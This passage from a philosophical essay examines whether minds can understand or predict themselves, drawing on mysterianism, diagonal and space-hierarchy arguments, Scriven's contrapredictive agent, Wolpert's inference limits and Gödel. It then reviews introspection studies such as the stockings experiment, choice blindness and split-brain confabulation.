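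McGinn considered an idea close to Vlerick and Boudry's, that we might have the right explanation and still find it baffling because we know about brains through perception and about experiences through introspection. He doubted this, and asked whether we would really still be baffled if God gave us P. We might be, since physicists have had the equations of quantum mechanics for about a century and many of them still find the theory strange.

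Vlerick and Boudry's distinction also applies to the larger mind in the thought experiment, which finds its own thinking "mysterious". It might have a true theory of its own thinking and be able to say what would happen if any part of its brain were different, yet still find its thinking mysterious. It would then understand itself as well as physicists understand particles, and the claim that it doesn't understand itself would be false in the sense that matters most. It might also feel that it understood us perfectly when its theory of us was wrong.

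### Can we understand a problem but not its solution?

Dennett made another objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey can't understand electrons, but electrons don't puzzle it, because it can't understand questions about them either. Consciousness does puzzle humans, so our position is not much like the monkey's. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that if we really understand a problem, we must be able in principle to understand its solution.

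McGinn's 1989 paper contains an answer to both. He imagines a creature that can form concepts only of things it has perceived. It might notice that the pressure of a gas changes with its temperature, and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. In a later post, *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn adds that we may be able to ask some questions only in a confused form that points towards the right question. Such a creature would be puzzled without fully understanding the problem, so Kriegel's principle could be true even if the creature could never grasp the solution. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a published reply to Kriegel, also defends McGinn.

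One problem with this answer is that there may be no property P to find, if our question about consciousness is confused. Vlerick and Boudry compare the search for P to asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body. Nobody should expect a natural explanation of that, because the question assumes something false. A larger mind might then explain everything about us without finding P, and tell us that we had asked the wrong question.

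Demircioğlu (2016) raises a different problem in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*. McGinn argues that no spatial property could explain consciousness, which implies that P is not spatial. But philosophers say that Descartes's theory of the soul is not a natural explanation because it explains the mind by something outside space. If P is also outside space, it is hard to see how it could be the ordinary natural property that McGinn promised. He could say that P is spatial and only seems not to be, but then he would lose his main reason for thinking that we could never perceive it.

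Nagel agrees with much of McGinn's diagnosis but is more hopeful. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998), he takes our failure to understand how mind and body are related as a sign that our present concepts are inadequate and need to develop. He has in mind a future way of looking at the "squishy brain" that would let us see it as tasting chocolate, though he admits this is inconceivable now. If he is right, a larger mind might understand the relation before we do, but we could eventually understand it too.

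### Permanent nine-year-olds

Nagel thinks there may be things we can never conceive of. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he considers people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives, and who will never conceive of some things that we can. He then imagines beings as far above us as we are above these people. Such beings might conceive of things that we never could. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that Nagel was arguing against the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Deutsch's claim that humans can understand anything that any being can is closely related to that view.

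Nagel reportedly said that nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers (2013) doubted the comparison. The reader thought that nine-year-olds are clever and may lack only time and information, so they might eventually understand the equations if they kept the same brain forever and went on learning.

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen replied that a brain with a finite capacity for storage and calculation presumably has a finite capacity for understanding. He also distinguished partial from complete understanding, and said that nobody completely understands even a car, because there are infinitely many facts about it, including its exact, unrounded mass. By that standard, no finite mind could completely understand a human or even a worm. A larger mind could fully explain us only if a full explanation can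 omit many facts.

Edward finds Nagel's argument unconvincing, because it shows why we naturally believe some things are beyond us but isn't a reply to philosophers who think they have good reasons to deny it. He offers another example, in which a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show the moves on the board. The child has every concept the explanation uses, such as king and move, but can't follow it and never will.

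A small working memory could be part of what is wrong with the child's mind, though Edward doesn't say what the problem is. If the losing player has three possible replies to each of the winner's first three moves, the game could go 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and the child has to see that all of them end in checkmate. More working memory might well help with this, but it would not give anyone a concept they were unable to form.

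Nagel's comparison also leaves open how well beings at each level understand the minds below them. Many adults understand Maxwell's equations, but no adult can explain in detail how a nine-year-old's brain produces a single thought.

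## Can a mind predict itself as well as a larger mind could predict it?

Computer scientists can prove something close to the asymmetry claim, though for machines and prediction rather than minds and understanding. A machine with about twice the memory of another can work out whether the other will ever stop, but no machine can do this for every machine of its own size.

### A machine with 20 bits

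A machine with 20 bits of memory has at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. If nothing outside affects the machine while it runs, and its present state always determines its next one, then it will loop forever once it returns to an earlier state. Such a machine can't take 1,048,576 steps without repeating a state, so if it is still running after that many, it will never stop.

An observer can therefore find out whether the machine stops by simulating it and counting the steps. This takes 20 bits for the machine's current state, about 20 more for the counter, and a little extra for the machine's rules if they are short. At a million steps a second, the observer gets an answer in about a second. In general, a machine with *s* bits has at most 2ˢ states, and a counter of about *s* bits can count that many steps, so the observer needs roughly 2*s* bits.

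By Hayek's count, an explainer must be enormously more complex than what it explains, but here twice the memory is enough because the observer only has to follow one machine.

The observer also needs time, and this quickly becomes the harder requirement. For a machine with 300 bits, the observer needs a little over 600 bits, less than a 100-character text message takes up. But the machine may have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that simulated a billion billion steps a second would need about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe to go through them all. Calude and colleagues cite a physical limit, based on quantum uncertainty and the speed of light, that makes any computation of more than 10³⁰ steps infeasible. A machine with only 100 bits could run for more steps than that.

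The observer can sometimes save time by simulating two copies of the machine, one running twice as fast as the other. If the two copies are ever in the same state again after they start, the machine is in a loop. This method takes no more memory than counting, and it works quickly if the loop is short. The observer can also save time by understanding the machine's rule. Suppose a 300-bit machine starts with every bit at 0, adds one at each step, and stops when every bit is 1. It will take 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps, but anyone who knows the rule can see at once that it will stop.

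### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone says they have written a program called Forecaster that uses 1,000 bits of working memory. They say it can read the text of any program that uses no more memory than that and correctly print whether the program will ever stop when given its own text to read. The text a program reads doesn't count towards its working memory.

We can use Forecaster to write a second program, Contrary, which runs Forecaster on whatever text it receives. If Forecaster prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Forecaster prints "never stops", Contrary stops. Contrary needs no more working memory than Forecaster does.

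We can now give Contrary its own text. Contrary runs forever if Forecaster prints that it will stop, and stops if Forecaster prints that it will run forever. Either way, Forecaster is wrong about a program that uses no more memory than Forecaster does, so Forecaster's author can't keep the promise. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

A program with a little over 2,000 bits could predict Contrary correctly by simulating it and counting the steps. But the method used to build Contrary can also build a larger version that this program can't predict correctly.

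The space hierarchy theorem generalises this result ("space" is the computer scientist's word for memory). It applies to machines whose memory grows with the length of the question. Under certain technical conditions, if one memory limit grows faster than another, machines within the larger limit can solve some problems that no machine within the smaller limit can. For example, if *n* is the length of the question, some problems can be solved with memory proportional to *n* log *n* but not with memory proportional to *n*.

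This is almost the same as the first of the two cases we invented to test Pugh's saying, in which every brain could understand brains up to half as complex as itself. If complexity means memory, and understanding a machine means having a general method for predicting whether machines of its size will stop, then the asymmetry claim is true of machines.

The argument shows only that Forecaster fails in at least one case, and nobody would write Contrary except to make Forecaster fail. Forecaster might still be right about every useful program. Forecaster's author could add a line that gives the right answer for Contrary, but someone could then write a new Contrary based on the improved version.

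The argument also does not rule out particular machines that can predict themselves. A program can print "I will stop in ten seconds", wait ten seconds and stop. A set of traffic lights that cycles through the same four states all day could display which comes next.

A computer can also simulate itself, since a program can contain its own text, but not always fast enough to predict its own results. Calude and colleagues give a short proof. If a computer could always predict its results before reaching them, it could do so even when running its fastest program for reaching some result. The prediction would then be a program that reaches the same result faster than the fastest one, which is impossible.

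If a chess player is already thinking as efficiently as she can, she has no quicker way to learn which move she will choose than to finish thinking. A larger mind with faster parts could run through the same thoughts and know her move before she did.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Philosophers were arguing about self-prediction before computer scientists proved the space hierarchy theorem. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) summarises three arguments Popper gave in 1950 that no predictor could fully predict its own future. Two rest on the idea that a physical predictor can't describe its own describing, or hold enough information about itself. Hayek raised much the same difficulty about a picture of the world that has to include itself.

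Popper also uses Gödel's work to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer one question, namely whether the information it will have by then is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a computer that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question. Anyone, including the computer, could then predict the error message. They add that Popper himself seems to admit his arguments are not fully convincing.

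People often say that they will be home by six and then get home by six, so at least some predictions about oneself succeed. Some later writers still go further than the arguments above allow. Takács, for example, maintains that it is objectively impossible for a physical agent to predict itself.

The British brain researcher Donald MacKay was more interested in what happens when people hear predictions about themselves. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagines a super-scientist who can see everything in your brain and writes a description of it for you to read. If the description is about your metabolism, you can believe it without making it false. If it is about your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast you breathe, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose you breathe 12 + *b*/4 times a minute after reading that your rate is *b*. The scientist can make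 the description correct by writing 16, whereas writing 12 would make you breathe 15 times a minute.

A scientist might describe the part of your brain that would store the description. MacKay thinks you could not be right to believe this description, because believing it would change the part it describes. The scientist can rely on it only by keeping it from you. MacKay calls the description "logically indeterminate" for you, and he denies that it is the truth about you, because he thinks anyone would be right to believe the truth.

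MacKay seems too quick to assume that no description could account for its own effect. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is correct, even though it describes itself. Some description of your brain may become accurate when you believe it, just as one breathing rate became accurate when you read it. Whether such a description exists depends on how your brain works.

Rummens and Cuypers object to his idea of truth. What people do often depends on what they have heard, so a prediction can be true even if hearing it would have made it false. Suppose your friends are secretly planning a party for you. You can't correctly believe "There is going to be a party and I don't know about it", because once you believe there will be a party, you know about it. But the sentence is still true of you, and your friends know it.

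Your friends know something about you that you can't know, although they are no cleverer than you. If a larger mind can't know this kind of thing about itself, a smaller mind could still know it and tell others.

### Someone who wants to be unpredictable

Public forecasts raise the same problem. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster who knows how voters will react to a forecast can sometimes publish one that comes true. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, points out that this isn't always possible. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, 4% of all voters, will switch to her rival if they hear that she is going to win. She then loses with 48% if the pollster forecasts that she will win, and wins with 52% if the pollster forecasts that she will lose.

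The pollster can avoid this by keeping the forecast secret. Scriven, a philosopher, described a person against whom even secrecy fails. He calls people "contrapredictive" if they care more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option they end up with. Suppose Ann is like this, and has to choose between tea and coffee. A predictor has some information about her, she knows what it is, and she has time to work out everything that follows from it. Scriven's argument then goes like this:

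1. Suppose the information implies that Ann will choose tea, and that she will in fact choose tea.
2. Ann can work out what the information implies, so she knows that the predictor expects her to choose tea.
3. She would rather prove the predictor wrong than drink tea, so she chooses coffee.

This contradicts the first step, so the information must imply something false about her choice, or nothing at all. The predictor can't avoid the problem by expecting Ann to do this and reversing the prediction, because Ann can work that out too.

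A third person could still predict what Ann will do, as long as she isn't trying to defy that person too. Scriven notes that she can't defy everyone. If she has five options and five people each predict a different one, one of them will be right.

Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem. Learning more about Ann may make some new predictions possible, but there will always be others that she can defeat.

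The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the next year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, which found a hidden premise in the argument. Ann's success means little if the predictor ran out of time, so Scriven has to assume that the predictor can finish its calculation and that Ann can finish reconstructing it. But how much calculation each needs to do depends on how much the other does, so it may be impossible for both to finish.

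Suppose the predictor has to go through every step of Ann's reasoning and then take at least one more, and Ann has to do the same with the predictor's reasoning. If Ann takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs at least 1,001, but then Ann needs at least 1,002. Each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible.

Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker conclusions that for any particular Ann, some possible predictor can calculate enough to predict her, and that for any particular predictor, some possible Ann can calculate enough to avoid being predicted. They also consider an Ann who can calculate without limit and put off her choice until she has finished. A predictor without limits could do the same, and then neither would ever stop. They deny that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle.

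Their reply fits the asymmetry claim quite well. A larger mind could calculate far more than a human, so it could predict even a human who was trying to defy its predictions. But it might fail to predict another mind of its own size, and it certainly couldn't out-calculate itself. It also couldn't keep its predictions secret from itself, as it could from us.

This matters only if the larger mind wants to defy its own predictions. Gödel thought someone who knew themselves completely would not want to. Calude and colleagues quote notes of a conversation in which he said a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but no "mischievous person" would learn it. He saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

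Rummens and Cuypers think that Lewis and Richardson miss the point, because no amount of calculation would help if the predictor had to reveal the prediction. In their version, a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper before a referendum, and a voter reads the slip and votes the other way. If *P* is the number on the slip and *A* is the vote, a correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the voter makes sure that *A* = 1 − *P*. Neither value of *P* satisfies both equations.

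They also point out that the predictor may know what the vote will be, and why, even if it can't announce it correctly. Suppose the predictor always writes 0 when it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the vote will be 1. But the predictor can't write 1 on the slip, because then the vote would be 0.

A mind's prediction of itself affects what it predicts much more than most predictions do. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the gravitational pull of their computers when they predict where Jupiter will be.

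### Questions about one's own answer

The most general argument of this kind comes from David Wolpert, then a computer scientist at NASA. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats prediction, observation and memory as cases of what he calls inference, because in each one someone sets up a device, asks it about the world, and gets an answer.

Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history *u*, an inference device has a setup *X*(*u*), which includes the question it has to answer, and a conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is yes or no. Suppose we want to know some quantity Γ, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is some setup *x* such that

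*Y*(*u*) = yes exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ, for every history *u* in which *X*(*u*) = *x*.

For each possible temperature, such as 20 degrees, we can set up the device so that it is certain to be right about whether the temperature will be that value.

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer something. For example, a box that lights a green lamp for yes and a red lamp for no can't correctly answer the question "Will your red lamp light up?" If the green lamp lights up, the box has answered yes, but the red lamp hasn't lit up. If the red lamp lights up, the box has answered no, but the red lamp has lit up. The box would still fail if it had unlimited computing power, or if someone had put the correct answer in its program.

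Yet anyone who can see the lamps, even a child, can answer the question. The box fails because its answer changes what the right answer is, not because answering takes a larger mind.

Another of Wolpert's results looks more like an asymmetry between minds. Roughly, one device "strongly infers" another if it can reliably work out what the other would conclude from any setup. *Physical limits of inference* compares this to a universal computer's ability to run any other computer's programs. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), which uses the same framework, proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other. So if a larger mind could strongly infer us, we couldn't strongly infer it. But the theorem also applies to two devices of equal size, and it doesn't imply that a larger device can strongly infer a smaller one.

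Wolpert himself writes that these limits are often not relevant, since people usually want to know about particular things. For any one quantity, some possible device can infer it. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the limits on predicting a universe you belong to "always seemed pretty obvious to me", though he thought it could be useful to spell out the assumptions formally.

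### Set theory and arithmetic

A parallel from logic looks even more like the asymmetry claim. A formal theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Mathematicians usually formalise arithmetic with a list of axioms called Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, but standard set theory, which is much stronger, can prove it easily. In set theory we can construct the set of all natural numbers and prove that every axiom of Peano arithmetic is true of them. Correct reasoning from true axioms never leads to a false statement such as 0 = 1, so the axioms are consistent.

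Set theory can't prove its own consistency, if it is consistent. Mathematicians can add an axiom stating that set theory is consistent, and the new theory can then prove the consistency of the old one in a single line. But the new theory can't prove its own consistency, so they would need another axiom, and then another. Hayek imagined a similar series of brains, each able to explain the one below it but not itself.

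The parallel is weaker than it looks, because proving that a theory is consistent is only a small part of understanding it. Set theory can describe its own axioms and rules of proof exactly, prove that Gödel's theorem applies to it, and prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent. But it can't combine these last results into a proof that all its axioms are consistent together.

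A theory's proof of its own consistency also wouldn't be worth much. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory can prove that it is consistent. If we doubted set theory, we would learn nothing from such a proof, just as a person whose judgement we doubted couldn't reassure us by saying that it was sound.

### A blind spot that rocks share

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel tried to apply his theorem to people, arguing that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, explains that this argument works only if people reason by formal rules and never make mistakes. A single contradiction would let a formal theory prove every statement, but a person can make an arithmetic mistake without coming to believe everything.

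Charlesworth proposes a theorem that doesn't need these assumptions. It applies to any "agent", which means anything that gives at most one official answer to each question it receives. According to the theorem, at least one of these statements is true of every agent:

- No computer program can accurately simulate the agent's answers.
- There is a particular program such that, if we ask the agent whether the program will ever stop, the agent can't give the correct answer.

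The proof resembles the argument about Forecaster. If some program can simulate your answers, we can use it to write a second program that finds out whether you would say the second program stops. The second program then runs forever if you would say that it stops, and stops if you would say that it never does.

Charlesworth applies this to self-understanding using a standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. By this standard, nobody can understand human thinking if no program can simulate it. If some program can, there is a truth about a variant of that program that humans can't give as their answer. Charlesworth concludes that humans can't fully comprehend human thinking and have a "blind spot" concerning themselves. The same is true of any team of people without outside help.

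The theorem avoids the usual mistake of treating people as infallible, but it is too general to tell us much about minds. Charlesworth accepts that it applies to a rock. A program that does nothing can simulate a rock perfectly, and a rock can't answer any question correctly, so the second statement is true of it. A chess computer and a larger mind have blind spots too. But nobody would say the theorem explains why a rock doesn't understand itself.

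The blind spot is also very small. Charlesworth notes that an agent might accept the truth it missed if we asked about it differently, for example by asking whether a particular arithmetical statement is true. And because only the first answer counts, someone who corrected a wrong answer a minute later would still have failed.

A human might also fail to answer the question before running into any paradox, because it would be too long to read. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If the simulating program needed only one digit for each, someone who read 1,000 digits a minute without a break would take about 190,000 years to read it.

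A person can have such a blind spot and understand exactly why they have it. Someone who is asked "Will you answer no to this question?" can't correctly answer yes or no, but they can explain why both answers would be wrong. If this inability meant that they didn't understand their own thinking, nobody could understand themselves, however much memory they had.

### Why prediction is the wrong test

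Contrary is very easy to understand. It runs Forecaster and does the opposite of what Forecaster predicts. We could prove that Forecaster was wrong about it only because we knew how it worked. Rummens and Cuypers's voter is just as simple. In both cases, the predictor fails even though the thing it is trying to predict is easy to understand.

Scriven similarly distinguished explaining an action from predicting it. He thought that, quantum effects aside, what people and computers do could in principle be explained exactly, even when nobody could have predicted it. Ann may be unable to say in advance whether she will have tea or coffee. Afterwards she can explain that she chose coffee because the predictor expected tea and she wanted to prove the predictor wrong.

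A larger mind could be in the same position. It might know what every part of its brain does and how the parts produce its thoughts, but still have to finish thinking before it knew what it would decide. It would have what Hayek called an explanation of the principle. It could also work out afterwards, from a record of its brain, why it had made that decision, though this might take a long time.

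The results about memory show that a larger machine can have a general method for predicting smaller machines but not for predicting all machines of its own size. The asymmetry claim follows from this only if understanding one mind requires a method for predicting every possible mind of that size. We don't assume this about anything else. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to predict what every possible machine with the same number of parts would do.

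These theorems therefore give no reason to reject Hofstadter's view that a limit like Gödel's need not stop a mind from understanding itself. A larger mind might still find its own thinking mysterious, but probably for more ordinary reasons, such as being unable to observe most of what its brain does.

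## Why do people fail to see how their own minds work?

Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head can usually say how they did it. They might have multiplied 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, then added the two to get 408. But if we ask how they knew that 4 times 7 is 28, they can only say that they remembered it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives a similar example from George Miller. People can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they came up with it, they say that it just came to them.

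Someone who multiplied two six-digit numbers in their head would have a different problem. The calculation takes 36 small multiplications and many additions. They could report each step while doing it, but would forget most of the steps before the end. More working memory would help them report the whole calculation. It would not help them explain how they remembered that 4 times 7 is 28, because they are never conscious of that process.

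*Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, likewise distinguishes a cognitive limit (having too much information to keep in mind) from an introspective one (having no access to a mental process). So when an experiment shows that people don't know why they did something, we can ask whether more working memory would have helped.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people denied the effect because position, unlike knit or weave, doesn't seem like a good reason to prefer a stocking.

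People also reported influences that weren't there. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by thinking about what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inwards. If so, a stranger with the same theories should explain the behaviour equally well.

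Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a woman's long application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement.

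The researchers compared these answers with the real effects using a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For intelligence, participants scored 0.94, but people who were only guessing scored 0.98. For the other three judgements, participants scored −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so they had almost no idea what had influenced them. Yet their answers closely matched the guesses.

The shared mistakes are better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory than the shared successes. Two students who both get an exam question right may each know the answer, but if they keep making the same mistakes, they are probably using the same method.

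Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people can't report, and had used the wrong statistics. A reanalysis of the job application study found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. The researchers had also measured the real effects only as averages, by comparing groups who had read different versions of the application, so they couldn't tell what had influenced any one person. Someone who disliked the woman because she spilled coffee would count as mistaken if the coffee made no difference on average.

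Wrong reports also fall well short of showing that people have no access at all to how their minds work. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies can't show that people could *never* report accurately, for instance if interrupted in the middle of a decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what it should reveal in the stockings case. A shopper could be right that the last pair felt smoothest to her without knowing that it felt smoothest because it came last.

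More working memory would not have helped the shoppers, who had only four pairs of stockings to compare and could see where each one lay. They had no sign that a pair's position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by counting other people's choices, so the study suggests that introspection has a limit that outside observation can overcome. A shopper who remembered hundreds of her own past choices might have found the same pattern, but only by studying her behaviour, as a stranger could.

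### Choices that people can explain

Recent experiments show that people know much more about some of their choices than Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests. For *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the real weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices.

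The average correlation between the reported weights and the real ones was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57. About half of the participants choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which made their task easy. Without those participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The scientists guessed 0.44 on average, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

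Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made, and paid the observers more for accurate answers. The participants still did better. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much.

These results are compatible with the stockings study. The participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the researchers asked about features anyone would consider when renting a home. They didn't ask whether participants tended to prefer the home on the right of the screen. People may know quite well which reasons they are weighing and still miss an influence they would never count as a reason.

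Some participants described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance, but the researchers found no trait that predicted accuracy, not even reasoning ability. If a small working memory were the main obstacle, we would expect good reasoners, who tend to have more of it, to be more accurate. This evidence is indirect, since reasoning ability and working memory are not the same thing, but it doesn't support the idea that a bigger memory brings more insight.

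### A swapped photograph

The stockings study can't show that any one person's explanation of their choice was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

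People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Some of the reasons they gave could only have been about the wrong face. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason. The researchers called this choice blindness, and later found it with tastes and smells too. Hall (2010) reports that people noticed no more than half the swaps even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

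Johansson and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made with the reasons they gave for choices they had. Independent raters found the two equally confident, detailed and emotional. The researchers suggested that people may make up their reasons in ordinary cases too. But the comparison shows only that we can't recognise an invented reason by how confident or detailed it is, not that ordinary reasons are invented.

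Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, they ran the experiment on a computer, with eight swaps per person, and measured participants' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Afterwards they explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, and later picked out 115 of the 138 they had clearly not mentioned. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never mentioned any, but they seem to have noticed the swaps and gone along with them. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them anyway.

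People did much worse with black-and-white photographs of faces. A second group of 23 people later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't mentioned, or 29%. If people in the original study had silently noticed the same share of the swaps they let pass, they would still have missed about 60% of all the swaps. That estimate is rough, because people may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which faces were involved. Experimenters in the original study also used sleight of hand, which may have made people doubt their memory or feel awkward about accusing someone of cheating.

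Choice blindness may therefore be less common than it first seemed, and some of the remaining cases are failures of memory. People saw both faces clearly but couldn't remember them well enough to tell them apart a few seconds later. More working memory would probably have helped them notice the swap, so missing it points to a cognitive limit. But even someone who remembered both faces perfectly and caught every swap could be wrong about why they preferred one. They might credit the woman's smile when something else had attracted them.

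### Half an hour of questions

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, thought that people could learn to observe how they choose. They repeated the face experiment with 30 people, but after one of the three swaps they left the photograph face down on the table and interviewed the participant at length before showing it again. The interviewer asked participants to recall the moment they first saw the two faces and to describe what they did next, including how they had looked at the faces, what they had looked at first, and what happened just before they decided. The interviewer never asked why they had chosen a face, because that question tends to produce theories and justifications.

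People detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) think that results like these need not conflict with Nisbett and Wilson's. A person's first account of their thinking may be a poor guide to the processes behind it, but we can still learn from introspection if we don't expect it to be complete and objective.

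The interview may have improved people's memory of the face more than their insight into the choice. Those interviewed spent between 17 and 45 minutes recalling the original photograph before they saw the wrong one. In the ordinary version, people saw the wrong photograph within seconds, which may have interfered with their memory of the right one. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong, although the researchers checked the transcripts for hints. A better comparison would ask some people to spend half an hour describing the two faces, with no questions about how they chose. If they detected as many swaps, we would have no reason to think the questions about choosing had helped.

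People's accounts of the process itself are also hard to check. One participant described keeping the first face in mind and laying it over the second like a tracing. This may be what happened, but detecting the swap only shows that the participant remembered the first face.

Even so, the interviews suggest that people can report much more than they usually do. Participants' accounts averaged 2,900 words with the interview and 208 without it. Nobody can keep 2,900 words in mind at once, so the interviewer had to lead them back to one moment at a time. A mind with far greater working memory might manage this without help. If the reports are accurate, people's usual short answers partly reflect a cognitive limit, which patient questioning can help them get around.

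*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data about thinking. Ericsson and Simon held that people can report what is in their working memory if they do so straight away, as when they think aloud. When people describe their thinking only after they finish a task, they forget or invent a lot of it. A larger working memory should make verbal reports more complete, but only for thoughts that passed through working memory.

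### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

Some people confidently explain their actions even though the real reason never reached the part of their brain that controls speech. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture flashed on the left side of the patient's view reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

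*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known case. Researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said, with no sign of guessing, that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

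*A little history goes a long way*, a history of research on consciousness, describes another test that used written commands. When the words "stand up" reached only the patient's right hemisphere, he stood up and explained that he needed to stretch. Researchers suggested that he was uncomfortable finding his body doing something he hadn't decided to do, and that inventing a reason removed the discomfort.

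More working memory would not have helped these patients. The information about the snow or the command never reached the left hemisphere, so there was nothing to keep in mind. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) supports this with new patients. It compares three people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with a man who still had about one centimetre of it. One test was whether blindfolded patients could name an object in their left hand.

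The three patients with complete cuts showed the usual signs of disconnection, but the man with one centimetre left uncut showed none. He also did worse than two of the others on tests of working memory and related skills. The signs therefore seem to have depended on whether the hemispheres were connected, not on how much the patient could keep in mind. We can't be sure, because there were only four patients and the man's operation was years earlier than the others', which gave his brain longer to adapt. The researchers also didn't test whether he invented reasons for his actions.

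Blindsight is a similar case, but it doesn't involve surgery to the corpus callosum. People with damage to the part of the brain that first receives visual signals may say they see nothing in part of their field of view. Yet when asked to guess what is there, they do far better than chance. They are using visual information that never becomes part of what they consciously see. Split-brain patients and people with blindsight provide the clearest evidence that introspection has limits.

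Healthy people also seem not to notice when information about themselves is missing. *Action agency and responsibility* (Frith, 2014) discusses work by the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod showing that we are unaware of how little we know about our own actions, and so are happy to make up stories about their causes. The novelist Scott Bakker has built a theory of the mind on this kind of blindness.

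### Do we interpret ourselves as we interpret others?

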